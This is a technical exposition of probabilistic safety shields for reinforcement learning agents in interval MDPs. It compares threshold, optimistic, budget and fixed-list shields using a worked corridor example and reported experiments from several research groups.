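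The look-ahead $h$ matters as much as the threshold. In one of Brorholt's test environments, the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, and the more rewarding road is the dangerous one. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy ended in an unsafe state in 40.1% of runs. With 100 steps or more, it never did, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, raising $h$ from 6 to 200 cut unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5% and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24. These shields learned their ranges from data, but a shield with expert-specified ranges would miss the same dangers if its look-ahead were too short.

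### What the threshold guarantees

Coverage, the condition that the true probabilities lie inside the ranges, is enough to make the $\theta$ rule trustworthy. Let $T^*$ be the true transition function and $a$ an action that the $\theta$ rule allows in state $s$. Let $\pi$ be the policy that takes $a$ and then follows the safest continuation against the adversary. Under coverage, $T^*$ is one of the adversary's options, so

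$$1-\theta\ \leq\ Q_h(s,a)\ \leq\ \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{T^*}(\text{safe for } h \text{ steps}).$$

So in the real environment, at least one way of continuing after $a$ keeps the risk within $\theta$, and the calculation gives the designer one such way, $\pi$. Galesloot's group proves this for ranges built from data. If all the ranges hold together with a probability of at least 90%, the guarantee holds for every state and action at once with a probability of at least 90%. The proof also applies to an expert's ranges if they have coverage.

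The guarantee covers what remains possible after an action, not what the agent will actually do next. An agent that repeatedly takes allowed risks can therefore exceed $\theta$ over a whole run. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness in shields that judge each decision separately.

The fallback has no such guarantee, because the actions it allows have a worst-case safety below $1-\theta$. Coverage then implies only that the true safety is at least the calculated worst-case value, which may be close to zero.

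The fallback can also, oddly, make the shield stricter where less risk lies ahead. Suppose the corridor's limit is 1% and $\kappa$ is 0.02. In the first five cells, even slow steps exceed the limit in the worst case, so the fallback applies. It allows fast steps because they are only about 1.8 percentage points less safe than slow ones. From the sixth cell on, where less risk remains, slow steps meet the limit, so the $\theta$ rule applies and the shield blocks fast steps. With $\kappa$ at 0.01, the default in Brorholt's experiments, the shield blocks fast steps everywhere.

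Even with a small $\kappa$, the shield can block nothing when the ranges are nearly uninformative. If each slip chance could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.9999, both speeds have a worst-case safety of at most 0.0001 in every cell. These values are well within $\kappa$ of each other, so the fallback allows both speeds. With the expert's ranges and the 5% limit, the corridor never needs the fallback.

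In Brorholt's experiments, worst-case shields relied mainly on the fallback until the ranges were first updated, after 1,000 training runs. In four of the five environments, the $\theta$ rule usually replaced the fallback after one or two updates, though less reliably with the wider statistical ranges. In the fifth, an aircraft has to avoid another plane whose altitude changes at random. There the shield mostly kept using the fallback, and the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of runs although $\theta$ was 5%.

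### Assuming the best case instead

A designer can reverse the sorting in the adversary's procedure, so that the safest next states receive the spare probability first. In the three-outcome example, this gives a safety of about 0.971 instead of 0.909. With $\theta$ at 5%, the resulting best-case shield allows the step that the worst-case shield blocks. Brorholt's group calls the best-case shield "optimistic".

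Coverage also guarantees something about the optimistic shield, but the other way round. Its safety figures are never lower than the true ones, so if an action fails the $\theta$ rule even in the best case, it really is too risky. The optimistic shield therefore never blocks an action that the $\theta$ rule would allow with the true probabilities, as long as some action qualifies. But it may allow actions that are much too dangerous. The corridor shows how far apart the two versions can be. These are the risks from the first cell:

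| Probabilities used | Fast now, slow afterwards | Slow throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 3.75% | 1.98% |
| True values | 0.85% | 0.50% |
| Best case | 0.19% | 0.10% |

At the 5% limit, all three allow the robot to go fast. At 1%, the worst-case shield does not allow even slow steps from the first cell, while the optimistic shield allows fast ones. The optimistic shield still allows fast steps at 0.5%. Their true risk is 0.85%, so it is right at 1% but wrong at 0.5%. The designer cannot tell from the ranges which of these situations the robot is in.

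In Brorholt's results for the aircraft task, the worst-case shield sometimes led to less safe policies than the optimistic one. The agent first found an imperfect route, and the data narrowed the ranges along it. Less explored states still had wide ranges and so looked worse, which led the worst-case shield to keep the agent on that route. This could only happen because the ranges depended on where the agent had been. An expert's starting ranges don't have that bias, although later data could introduce it.

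### A test on recorded data

Galesloot's group tested the threshold shield in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent cannot experiment and learns from a fixed set of recorded runs of an existing policy, the baseline. They added the shield to two algorithms for safe policy improvement, which aims to find a policy that probably performs no worse than the baseline, within a small error. "Safe" here refers only to performance, so if the baseline often enters unsafe states, the improved policy can do so too.

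One of the algorithms, SPIBB, copies the baseline's behaviour for any action that appears only a few times in the data for a given state, and optimises the rest. The other, DUIPI, lowers the estimated value of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. In both cases the researchers applied the shield before learning began. They divided the baseline's probability of taking a blocked action equally among the allowed ones, and the algorithm could not choose the blocked action afterwards.

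The ranges came from the recorded data alone, with at least a 90% probability of coverage. The experiments used four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | States | What the agent must avoid | Tolerated risk $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | Five trap states in a randomly generated model | 20% |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | Going over a waterfall in a boat | 20% |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | Holes in slippery ice | 20% |
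| Pac-Man | about 118,000 | Two randomly moving ghosts | 1% |

The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Each time, they recorded a new dataset with the baseline, ran the algorithms with and without the shield, and scored the resulting policies on the true model. They reported the average reward across all runs and across the worst ten (1%).

With little data, the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded ones on both measures. With plenty of data, both ended at similar levels, but the shielded agents needed less data to reach them. The gain was generally larger in the worst 1% of runs. On Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake with small datasets, neither kind of agent reached the goal, but the shielded agents learned to avoid the holes, while the unshielded agents took unsafe actions.

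It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the worst-case calculation, because the shield also used the graph and the list of unsafe states, which the unshielded algorithms did not. This knowledge helps most when data are scarce. The theorem behind the shield assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold, which was probably false in many states when datasets were small. On Frozen Lake, an action that appears 100 times in the data gets a margin of about 0.2 on either side of each estimated probability, which is too wide for the shield to approve a long walk among holes. The shield handles such states with the $\kappa$ rule, which has no guarantee, so the runs with the largest gains probably relied heavily on that rule. It is also unclear which $\kappa$ was used for Wet Chicken, because the paper lists 0.05 in one table and 0.5, which would block very little,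 in another.

The researchers also judged safety by the reward. Only unsafe states have negative rewards in these benchmarks, so a policy with a negative score must sometimes enter one. The shielded policies stayed above zero on average in three of the four benchmarks. But a positive score doesn't show that the risk is within $\theta$, since a policy can fall into a hole fairly often and still score above zero by reaching the goal.

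On some of their benchmarks, the shielded baseline did worse as the dataset grew, which matters for any shield whose ranges narrow over time. The researchers had kept $\theta$ fixed at a value that worked well with little data. When the ranges were wide, only actions far safer than $\theta$ required could pass the worst-case test. As more data narrowed the ranges, riskier actions passed too, and the baseline, which chose partly at random, began to take them. A designer who sets $\theta$ based on a shield's behavior under an expert's wide starting ranges would probably run into the same problem and have to lower $\theta$ later to keep the shield as strict as before.

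## Can the shield limit the risk of a whole run?

In the corridor, the threshold shield allows a fast step in every cell, because each check supposes that the robot will go slow from then on. An agent that earns more for speed has no reason to do that. If it goes fast in all ten cells, its worst-case risk is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{10} \approx 18.3\%,$$

against a limit of 5%. With the true slip chance of 0.004 the risk is only 3.9%, so this robot would happen to stay within the limit, but a designer who knows only the ranges cannot count on that. Brorholt and colleagues accept the weakness to keep the computation manageable. Their shield has no memory, so it treats a robot that has already gone fast nine times exactly like one that has always gone slow.

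To limit the risk of the whole run, a shield needs some record of the past. But a complete record is not always enough, even when the designer knows every probability.

### Why a shield cannot allow every safe policy

Heck and colleagues study shields for MDPs with exact probabilities. Each shield takes as input the run so far, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions, and the agent's next choice. It then passes that choice on or replaces it. Ideally, a shield is both safe, meaning that every policy meets the risk limit once the shield has corrected it, and permissive, meaning that it never changes a policy that already meets the limit. When no risk is allowed, the classical shield has both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield has both.

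The proof uses an example in which chance sends a robot to room A or room B, each with probability one half, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. In either room the robot can take a harmless action or a fatal one that is certain to cause failure. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room fails half the time, which meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always fails. When the robot chooses the fatal action in room A, the shield cannot determine what the robot would have done in room B. Blocking the action may interfere with a safe policy, but if the shield allows it, it must block the fatal action in room B, which interferes with a different safe policy. An exact model is an interval model whose ranges have zero width, so the result applies to interval models too.

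The corridor doesn't have this problem because it has no forks. A robot in the fifth cell must have passed through the first four, so the record of its choices covers everything its policy has done so far.

Heck's group offers two simple shields that each give up one of the properties. Their "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere outside the current run, but it is not optimistic about the probabilities. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken along the run, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it, and blocks risky actions once the total exceeds the extra risk that the limit allows. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but in the example it allows the fatal action in both rooms. The "pessimistic" shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It is always safe,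 but it blocks the fatal action in both rooms, and in the experiments it was about as strict as a shield with no tolerance for risk.

Saturated shields lie between these two. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. The example has many. One allows the fatal action only in room A, another only in room B, and others allow it in each room with limited probability. To build towards a saturated shield, Heck's group starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of agents' past choices. They add each choice to the allowed ones if the worst policy that the enlarged shield permits still meets the limit. The order matters, because an early addition can use up the allowed risk that a more useful one would need.

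They tested these shields on a slippery grid with a pit, two drone deliveries and a power-management task, with risk limits from 1% to 20%. They compared them with a shield that allows any action whose risk is within a fixed margin of the safest one, much like the $\kappa$ rule. On power management with a limit of 1%, the fixed-margin shield blocked nothing, and a reward-seeking agent failed 47.9% of the time. The shield built from a log kept the same agent's failure rate to 1.0% while allowing 79% of its choices. On one drone task with a limit of 20%, the log-built shield allowed 66% of the choices, compared with 21% for the shield with no tolerance and 24% for a memoryless version of the log-built shield.

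The shield can also grow as the agent operates, but only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could approve the fatal action in room A once the robot reached A, and in room B once the robot reached B. The robot would then always fail, even though each version of the shield would be safe on its own.

### The budget shield

The budget shield avoids the impossibility by requiring more information from the agent. Along with each action, the agent outputs how much risk it may still take in each state the action could lead to. In the two-room example, it has to divide its 50% before chance picks the room. It can assign 100% to room A and nothing to room B, or the reverse, or 50% to each. The shield can then account for what the agent may do in the other room, so it can allow the fatal action in room A without exceeding the limit.

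*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield that limits the risk of a whole run when the transition probabilities are known exactly. In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended it to robust MDPs, including interval models.

**An upper bound on the unavoidable risk.** The designer computes a number $\beta(s)$ for every state, which is 1 in unsafe states. In every other state it must satisfy the robust Bellman inequality

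$$\min_{a}\ \max_{T(s,a,\cdot)\,\in\,\mathcal{T}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\beta(s')\ \leq\ \beta(s).$$

Like the guessed risks described earlier, $\beta(s)$ is then an upper bound on the worst-case risk. In the corridor's first cell, the exact value is 1.98%. If the value at the start exceeds the limit $p$, the designer cannot build the shield.

The shield stores a risk budget $y$, the risk still allowed for the run, which starts at $p$. For each action $a$ it might take, the agent proposes a budget $v(s')$ for every possible next state $s'$. Each budget must be at least $\beta(s')$, the risk that remains even with the safest continuation from $s'$. Unsafe states therefore always have a budget of 1.

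**The spending rule.** The agent may choose at random among several pairs of an action and its budgets. The shield accepts a probability distribution $\rho$ over such pairs if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,v)\sim\rho}\left[\ \max_{T(s,a,\cdot)\,\in\,\mathcal{T}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,v(s')\ \right]\ \leq\ y.$$

The expected next budget must not exceed the current one, even if the adversary picks the worst probabilities. When the run reaches a new state $s'$, the budget $v(s')$ becomes the current budget $y$.

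Suppose the robot takes a fast step in the corridor's first cell. In the worst case it falls with probability 0.02, which uses a budget of 1, and reaches the second cell with probability 0.98. The rule requires $0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times v \leq 0.05$, so the robot can carry at most 3.06% into the second cell. Nine slow steps from there need only 1.79%, so the shield allows the fast step. A second fast step would need 3.56%, which is more than the 3.06% available. The table gives the budget at several points if the robot always carries forward the most the rule permits.

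| Where the robot is | Budget left | Budget a fast step needs | Fast step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cell | 5.00% | 3.75% | Allowed |
| Second cell, after a fast step | 3.06% | 3.56% | Blocked |
| Second cell, after a slow step | 4.81% | 3.56% | Allowed |
| Tenth cell, after nine slow steps | 3.27% | 2.00% | Allowed |
| Tenth cell, after one fast and eight slow steps | 1.50% | 2.00% | Blocked |

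The robot can therefore take one fast step in ten with probability 1, in any cell. Taking a second fast step with probability 1 would raise the worst-case risk from 3.75% to 5.5%.

Randomising lets the robot use the rest of the risk budget. After a fast step in the first cell, it may go fast in the second cell with probability 0.72 and slow otherwise, provided it goes slow from the third cell on. The worst-case risk is then 5.5% if it goes fast in the second cell and 3.75% if it goes slow, which averages 5%. The limit applies to the policy as a whole, so some runs have a risk above 5%.

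*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example in which the best permitted policy has to randomise. One action has a reward of 1 and leads to a cost of 1, the other has no reward and no cost, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.5. The best permitted policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, but a shield that checks each action separately would always block the rewarding one. The ProSh shield needs no model of the environment. It estimates the lowest achievable cost from experience and uses the estimate in place of $\beta$, so its guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is.

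### What the budget guarantees

The budget shield is sound, meaning that every policy it accepts keeps the worst-case risk within $p$. The expected budget starts at $p$ and never rises, whatever the adversary does. A failed run has a budget of 1 and no budget is negative, so the probability of having failed is at most the expected budget, and so at most $p$. The agent always has a permitted move, because the budget in each state is at least the risk of the safest continuation from there, and the shield therefore needs no equivalent of the $\kappa$ rule.

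Soundness in the real environment also requires that the ranges contain the true transition probabilities, whether the ranges are statistical intervals, as they are for Hamel-De le Court's group, or come from an expert. If the expert's ranges are wrong, the shield miscalculates how much of the risk budget each action uses and can exceed the limit as badly as the threshold shield does.

A second theorem concerns reward. If $\beta$ is exact, then for every policy that is safe against the adversary, the shield accepts a policy that earns the same reward. If $\beta$ is somewhat too high, the loss is at most $2B\epsilon$, where $B$ bounds the total reward of a run and

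$$\epsilon = \frac{\text{largest error in } \beta}{\text{largest error in } \beta\ +\ p - \beta(s_0)}.$$

In the corridor, an error of 0.1 percentage points in $\beta$ gives an $\epsilon$ of about 3%. The theorem requires $\beta(s_0)$ to be strictly below $p$, so the agent must start with some budget to spare. If the shield uses a simplified model, the history of that model must also determine the history of the full one, because otherwise the shield could fail to distinguish two situations that require different behaviour.

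This theorem compares the shielded agent only with policies that are safe in the worst case. A policy that is safe in reality may not qualify. In the corridor, ten fast steps are within the limit under the true probabilities, but the budget shield does not allow them. A third theorem therefore bounds the loss compared with the best policy that is truly safe. It assumes that every candidate model has the same graph, and it adds to $\epsilon$ the term

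$$\frac{\eta H_{\max}}{\delta + \eta H_{\max}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the largest distance between an action's true transition probabilities and any that the ranges allow. The margin $\delta$ is how far some policy's worst-case risk falls below the limit. $H_{\max}$ bounds the expected number of steps until a run either fails or reaches a part of the model where it can no longer fail.

The term goes to zero as the ranges close in on the truth, so the shield eventually costs almost nothing. But the bound is useless long before that. For a model with $n$ states, counting any memory that the safety formula needs, Hamel-De le Court's group offers the general value

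$$H_{\max} = \frac{n}{q^{\,n}},$$

where, without a simplified model, $q$ is the smallest probability that the ranges allow for any transition. This grows exponentially with $n$. The corridor has twelve states, which the memory for "never enter the pit" doubles to 24, and the expert's smallest lower bound is 0.0001. The formula then gives about $10^{97}$ steps for a run that lasts at most ten. Even with the correct value of 10, the term is about 84%, because $\eta$ is 0.016 and $\delta$ is 0.03. A possible loss of $2B \times 0.84$ is more than the robot could earn in total. For rewards that count less the later they come, the paper has another bound, which avoids $H_{\max}$ by comparing the models over a limited number of steps, but it is just as uninformative with the corridor's ranges. None of this affects soundness.

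### Tests of the budget shield

In their 2025 experiments, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall gave the shield the exact safety-relevant probabilities. They used six environments, the largest a Pac-Man game with about 100,000 states, and risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. It also earned clearly more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two established algorithms that learn to respect a limit during training. An agent with no shield usually learned slightly faster, and much faster on two maps where the direct route to the goal crosses lava and the safe route is a detour.

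The 2026 experiments, already mentioned for their point-estimate baseline, removed the exact probabilities. The three environments came in two variants each:

- **Media Streaming:** The agent keeps a data buffer filled. In one variant it may use its fast action at most 50 times in 100 steps. In the other, a danger level that tends to rise with fast actions must stay below a cap. Each requirement must hold with probability 0.5.
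- **Color Bomb Gridworld:** The agent crosses a 15-by-15 grid on which 10% of its moves go astray. It must avoid bombs with probability 0.5 or, in the other variant, reach a medic within ten steps of touching one with probability 0.99.
- **Pac-Man:** The agent collects coins and avoids a ghost with probability 0.95 or, in a slippery variant, 0.5. The shield's model leaves out the coins, which reduces it to 4,624 states.

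Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built probability ranges from samples, which should all hold at once with 95% confidence, and compared four shields. One used the true probabilities and one used point estimates. The other two used the ranges, one with the true graph and the other with only a minimum transition probability to help work out the graph.

The shields with ranges met the required safety probability wherever the researchers could build them, while the point-estimate shield often fell short. With few samples, the shields with ranges were stricter than necessary, and the agents earned less reward. As the number of samples grew, the rewards approached those under the true probabilities.

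On slippery Pac-Man with few samples, the researchers could not build a shield from ranges because the ranges were so wide that even the safest policy had a worst-case risk above the limit. The threshold shield would have switched to the $\kappa$ rule and continued without a guarantee. Building no shield avoids running without a guarantee, but it leaves the designer with nothing to deploy. An expert's ranges might be narrow enough from the start to bring $\beta(s_0)$ below $p$, but these experiments used only ranges from samples.

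The researchers used only three random seeds and estimated the probability of meeting the requirement from 15 episodes. That is enough to expose large violations but is weak evidence about strict limits. On ordinary Pac-Man, where the limit is 5%, a policy that fails 10% of the time gets through 15 episodes without a failure about one time in five. In the first Media Streaming variant, safety depends only on the agent's own use of the fast action. With a known graph, the probability ranges do not affect the risk, so that variant is a weak test of shielding under uncertain probabilities.

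The implementation is also more restricted than the theory. The agent chooses the odds between two actions, but a simple rule sets the budgets by adding the same margin to $\beta$ in every possible next state. In the two-room example, this always gives each room 50%, so the agent can never use its whole budget in room A, even if the fatal action earns far more reward there. The shield stays sound but excludes some safe policies.

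The guarantee also begins only after sampling ends. At the largest sample size, 20,000 per state and action, slippery and ordinary Pac-Man each required more than 90 million simulated steps for each kind of action, all without a shield. Brorholt's group instead assumes that the agent can only start from the beginning and must collect its data by acting, so safety during data collection becomes part of the problem.

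### Fixed lists of actions

In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) limit the risk of whole runs without a budget. They work with systems, such as spacecraft, that have continuous states and unknown dynamics. They fit a statistical model to recorded data, divide the state space into small regions and build an interval MDP with one state per region. The intervals allow for errors in the fitted model, random disturbances and differences between points in the same region. The method needs a bound on how irregular the true dynamics can be, which data alone cannot supply.

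The algorithm starts by allowing every action in every state. It then computes the risk in each state, assuming that the adversary does its worst and the agent takes the most dangerous action still allowed. It removes every action whose risk reaches the limit and repeats the computation with the remaining actions until nothing changes. If a state would lose all its actions, the algorithm keeps the safest one. The guarantee covers every state whose final risk is below the limit, and it holds however the agent chooses among the remaining actions.

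Because the calculation assumes the worst behaviour, the shield needs no memory, but it must rule out in advance any combination of actions that would be too risky. In the corridor with a limit of 5%, the algorithm removes the fast step from the first eight cells and leaves it in the last two. An agent that takes both remaining fast steps has a worst-case risk of 5.5% from the first cell, so the guarantee does not hold from there. The designer can see this from the computed value and run the algorithm again with a stricter threshold of 3%. This leaves the fast step only in the tenth cell and lowers the worst-case risk to 3.75%, which meets the original limit.

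Reed and Lahijanian prove that their algorithm keeps "the maximal set" of safe policies. In the corridor, no single largest set of this kind exists. A list that allows a fast step in only one cell meets the 5% limit whichever cell it is, but combining any two of these ten lists would exceed it. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, instead maximise the number of allowed state-action pairs, subject to the requirement holding for all admissible probabilities. Their method handles models with hundreds of thousands of states. In the corridor it could still allow only one fast step, and the count would be the same for all ten cells.

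Hamel-De le Court's group calls Reed and Lahijanian's shields sound but overly conservative. The corridor example supports this, since the budget shield lets the agent choose the cell where it takes its fast step and use the leftover risk by randomising. How much this matters depends on the task. Heck's group found that shields without memory allowed far fewer actions than shields with memory on the drone tasks. On power management they sometimes allowed more, because the shields with memory needed more data to cover the many possible histories. A fixed list is also easier to combine with an existing controller, which doesn't have to track a budget.

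Reed and Lahijanian tested their shield on a system with two state variables and a risk limit of 5%. They simulated 1,000 steps from each of a million starting points and saw no violations. They then simulated an Earth-observing satellite with 35 actions, using an interval model with 51,450 states, and required safety only for the next two one-minute steps. A thousand satellites choosing actions at random all survived ten orbits with the shield, and all failed well before then without it. When the researchers required safety for all time, the algorithm found no safe action in any state. They suspect the model's ranges were too wide because the state variables left out too much, such as the direction in which the reaction wheels spin.

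## How much freedom do wide initial intervals cost?

Ten fast steps through the corridor would stay within the 5% limit under the true slip chances, but with the expert's ranges the budget shield is only certain to allow one. Lowering the upper end of the expert's range for a fast step, with everything else fixed, shows how quickly narrower ranges close this gap.

Call that limit $u$, and keep the upper limit for a slow step at 0.002. The lower limits don't matter here because the adversary always picks the upper ones. If the robot takes $k$ fast steps and $10-k$ slow ones, its worst-case risk is

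$$1-(1-u)^k\,(1-0.002)^{10-k}.$$

The shield allows the largest $k$ that keeps this risk at or below 5%. For example, with $u=0.01$, three fast steps give a risk of $1-0.99^3\times 0.998^7\approx 4.32\%$, and a fourth raises it to 5.09%.

| Upper limit for a fast step | Fast steps allowed | Worst-case risk | Risk with one more fast step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 of 10 | 3.75% | 5.49% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 10 | 4.32% | 5.09% |
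| 0.006 | 7 of 10 | 4.70% | 5.08% |
| 0.005 | 10 of 10 | 4.89% | none left |

The number of fast steps the shield allows rises in jumps as the expert lowers the limit $u$. Lowering it from 0.02 to 0.018 gives the robot no more freedom, because the second fast step only becomes available just below 0.0175, but lowering it from 0.0065 to 0.0051 adds four fast steps. Ten slow steps use 1.98 of the 5 percentage points, which leaves about 3, and each switch from slow to fast uses about $u-0.002$. The number of fast steps is therefore about $0.03/(u-0.002)$, rounded down, which grows faster and faster as $u$ falls. The expert doesn't need to find the true value of 0.004, because at 0.0051 the shield already allows all ten steps to be fast.

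Randomising smooths the jumps. If the robot takes one further fast step with a suitable probability, its average number of fast steps is 1.7, 3.9, 7.8 and 10 in the four rows. A wide range restricts the threshold shield much less. This shield assumes that the robot takes only slow steps afterwards, so it allows a fast step in any cell as long as $u$ is below about 0.033, but it doesn't limit the risk of the whole run.

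The loss of reward has been measured with intervals learned from data. In the gravity-well environment of Brorholt and colleagues, an agent whose shield used the true probabilities reached a final reward of 19.86, with 4.5% of runs unsafe. With their default worst-case shield, the reward was 8.27, with 3.9% of runs unsafe. The reward fell by more than half, while safety was almost the same. Interval width probably doesn't explain the whole loss, since a strict shield also keeps the agent from discovering good routes.

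### Where the caution comes from

The corridor makes it possible to change one thing at a time and count the fast steps again:

| Change to the expert's model | Fast steps allowed |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 of 10 |
| Upper limit for a fast step at its true value, 0.004 | 10 of 10 |
| Upper limit for a slow step at its true value, 0.0005 | 2 of 10 |
| Corridor half as long | 2 of 5 |
| Slip chances drawn at random from the ranges, instead of the worst | 4 of 10 |
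| Limit of 10% instead of 5% | 4 of 10 |

Length matters because the error in each step adds to the next. Let $\eta$ be the most probability that anyone would have to move to turn an action's true distribution into another one that the ranges allow. For an action with two outcomes, $\eta$ is at most the width of the range. Now take any policy, and let $e_k$ be the largest possible gap between its calculated and its true risk over $k$ steps. On the first step, a share of at least $1-\eta$ of the probability leads to the same next state in both models, and the gap from there is at most $e_{k-1}$. The rest leads to different states, where the gap is at most 1. So

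$$e_k \leq \eta + (1-\eta)\,e_{k-1}, \quad e_0 = 0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e_h \leq 1-(1-\eta)^h \leq h\eta.$$

The simpler bound on the gap is the width $\eta$ times the number of steps $h$. For ten fast steps, $\eta$ is 0.016, so the simpler bound is 16 percentage points and the sharper one is 14.9. The actual gap is 14.4 percentage points (18.3% versus 3.9%). *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) proves the sharper bound for pairs of Markov chains, which are MDPs without a choice of actions, and shows that no smaller bound holds for all pairs.

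The bound allows large gaps on longer tasks. Over 100 steps, the default look-ahead in Brorholt's experiments, an $\eta$ of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 63 percentage points. Keeping the gap within one percentage point requires an $\eta$ of about 0.0001. The same product appears in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' bound on lost reward, which covers the case where later rewards count less. Their bound compares the agent with one that switches to a certified policy after $T$ steps. Switching later gives up less reward but increases the model error $T\eta$.

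Without a time limit, even very narrow intervals can greatly change the result. Suppose a robot waits at a spot where, at each step, it has a 0.001 chance of leaving safely and a 0.001 chance of falling, so it eventually falls half the time. If both intervals run from 0.0001 to 0.0019, the adversary can shift 0.0009 of probability per step from leaving to falling, which raises the eventual risk from 50% to 95%.

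The interval model is also cautious because it allows every cell to have its worst slip chance at the same time. Suppose instead that each cell's slip chance were drawn independently, with every value in the expert's range equally likely. Ten fast steps would then end in the pit about 10% of the time, compared with 18.3% in the worst case. All ten draws would exceed 0.019 less than once in a trillion corridors, but the interval model treats that combination like any other. Suilen and colleagues warn in their survey that ignoring such likelihoods "may lead to overly conservative results". They describe an alternative in which the modeller supplies a probability distribution over the unknown values and asks for a policy that works for, say, 99% of that distribution.

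A distribution over the slip chances only helps if the modeller can justify it. If the floor is equally slippery in every cell, one bad value, rather than ten, is enough to make the slip chance 0.02 everywhere, and a designer who assumed the cells were independent would badly underestimate the risk. A model with shared parameters represents this case correctly. In other models, sharing parameters rules out combinations of values that cannot occur.

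The safety limit also determines how much freedom a given interval width removes. In the corridor, doubling the limit raises the number of fast steps from one to four, while halving the interval's upper bound for a fast step raises it only to three. However, a higher limit may accept real risk, whereas a more accurate interval only corrects an overestimate.

### Which ranges matter

A model can contain thousands of probability ranges, most of which have no effect on safety. For a fixed policy, the effect of a small change in one range is roughly the product of three numbers: how often the policy takes that action in that state, how much probability the change lets the adversary move, and how much the next states differ in safety. If any of these is zero, the width of the range does not reduce the agent's freedom. For example, if a step might drift to the left or right half of a cell and both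 halves are equally safe, the expert can leave that range at 0.1 to 0.9.

This is also why the average width of a model's intervals is a poor measure of its quality. Brorholt's group tracked the average distance between the true probabilities and the ones their shields used. Most of the improvement came with the first update. After that, the estimates for the transitions the agent used most kept improving, but the average barely changed.

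Sensitivity analysis gives the ranking directly. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, calculate how much the worst-case result changes when one input changes slightly. In their example, a vehicle delivers a package across five types of terrain, each with its own unknown chance of slipping, and the result is the expected number of steps. The researchers had between 12 and 60 samples for each type. They ranked the terrains in two ways:

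| Terrain | Samples so far | Change in expected steps per unit of slip chance | Change in worst-case steps per extra sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 36 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

The slip chance on terrain 4 has the largest effect on the journey, but 60 samples already give a fairly precise estimate of it. One more sample on terrain 1 would improve the worst case about forty times as much as one more on terrain 4. Terrain 3 has no effect because the vehicle's route never crosses it.

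They then tested the ranking on a grid with 100 terrain types and a drone model with 1,053 parameters. Always sampling the parameter with the largest effect on the worst case brought the result close to the true value faster than sampling the one with the widest range, sampling all parameters equally, or sampling by range width weighted by how often the system visits each parameter.

In the corridor, we can apply the same calculation to the policy with one fast and nine slow steps, assuming that each speed has one upper limit for all cells. A small change in the slow limit affects the worst-case risk almost nine times as much as the same change in the fast limit. But the fast limit is much further from its true value, so lowering it to that value would cut the risk by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the slow limit. An expert who thinks of fast steps as the dangerous ones might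 not bother to refine the range for slow steps.

Badings's method works only on Markov chains, so a shield designer must first fix a policy, and the ranking of parameters can change with the policy. The derivative doesn't exist at some points, for example where two next states are equally safe and the adversary has no unique choice. Finding the most influential parameter takes little time once the designer has the worst-case result. For a grid with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, computing the worst-case result took 340 seconds, and finding the most influential parameter took another 3.5. With 80,000 states, the worst-case computation did not finish within an hour.

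### Choosing the largest set of allowed actions

In the corridor, counting fast steps is enough because all the cells are alike. In most models, the designer must decide which actions to allow, and each allowed action leaves less of the permitted risk for the others. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) treat this as an optimisation problem for models with exact probabilities. They look for a multi-strategy, which allows one or more actions in each state, that meets the requirement whichever allowed actions the agent takes. Each blocked action carries a penalty, and the best multi-strategy has the lowest total penalty. They prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and they use mixed-integer linear programming to search for solutions.

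Huynh and colleagues extend this to interval MDPs. For every state $s$ and action $a$, their program has a variable $y_{s,a}$ that is 1 if the controller allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. Another variable, $x_s$, is a guaranteed probability of reaching the target from $s$. For a required probability $p$, the program maximises $\sum_{s,a} y_{s,a}$ under these conditions:

$$\sum_a y_{s,a} \geq 1, \qquad x_{s_0} \geq p, \qquad x_s = 1 \text{ in target states},$$

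$$x_s \leq \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,x_{s'} + M(1-y_{s,a}) \quad \text{for every admissible } T.$$

The constant $M$ is large enough that the last condition holds automatically for any action the controller blocks. For an allowed action, the condition prevents $x_s$ from exceeding the action's worst-case value.

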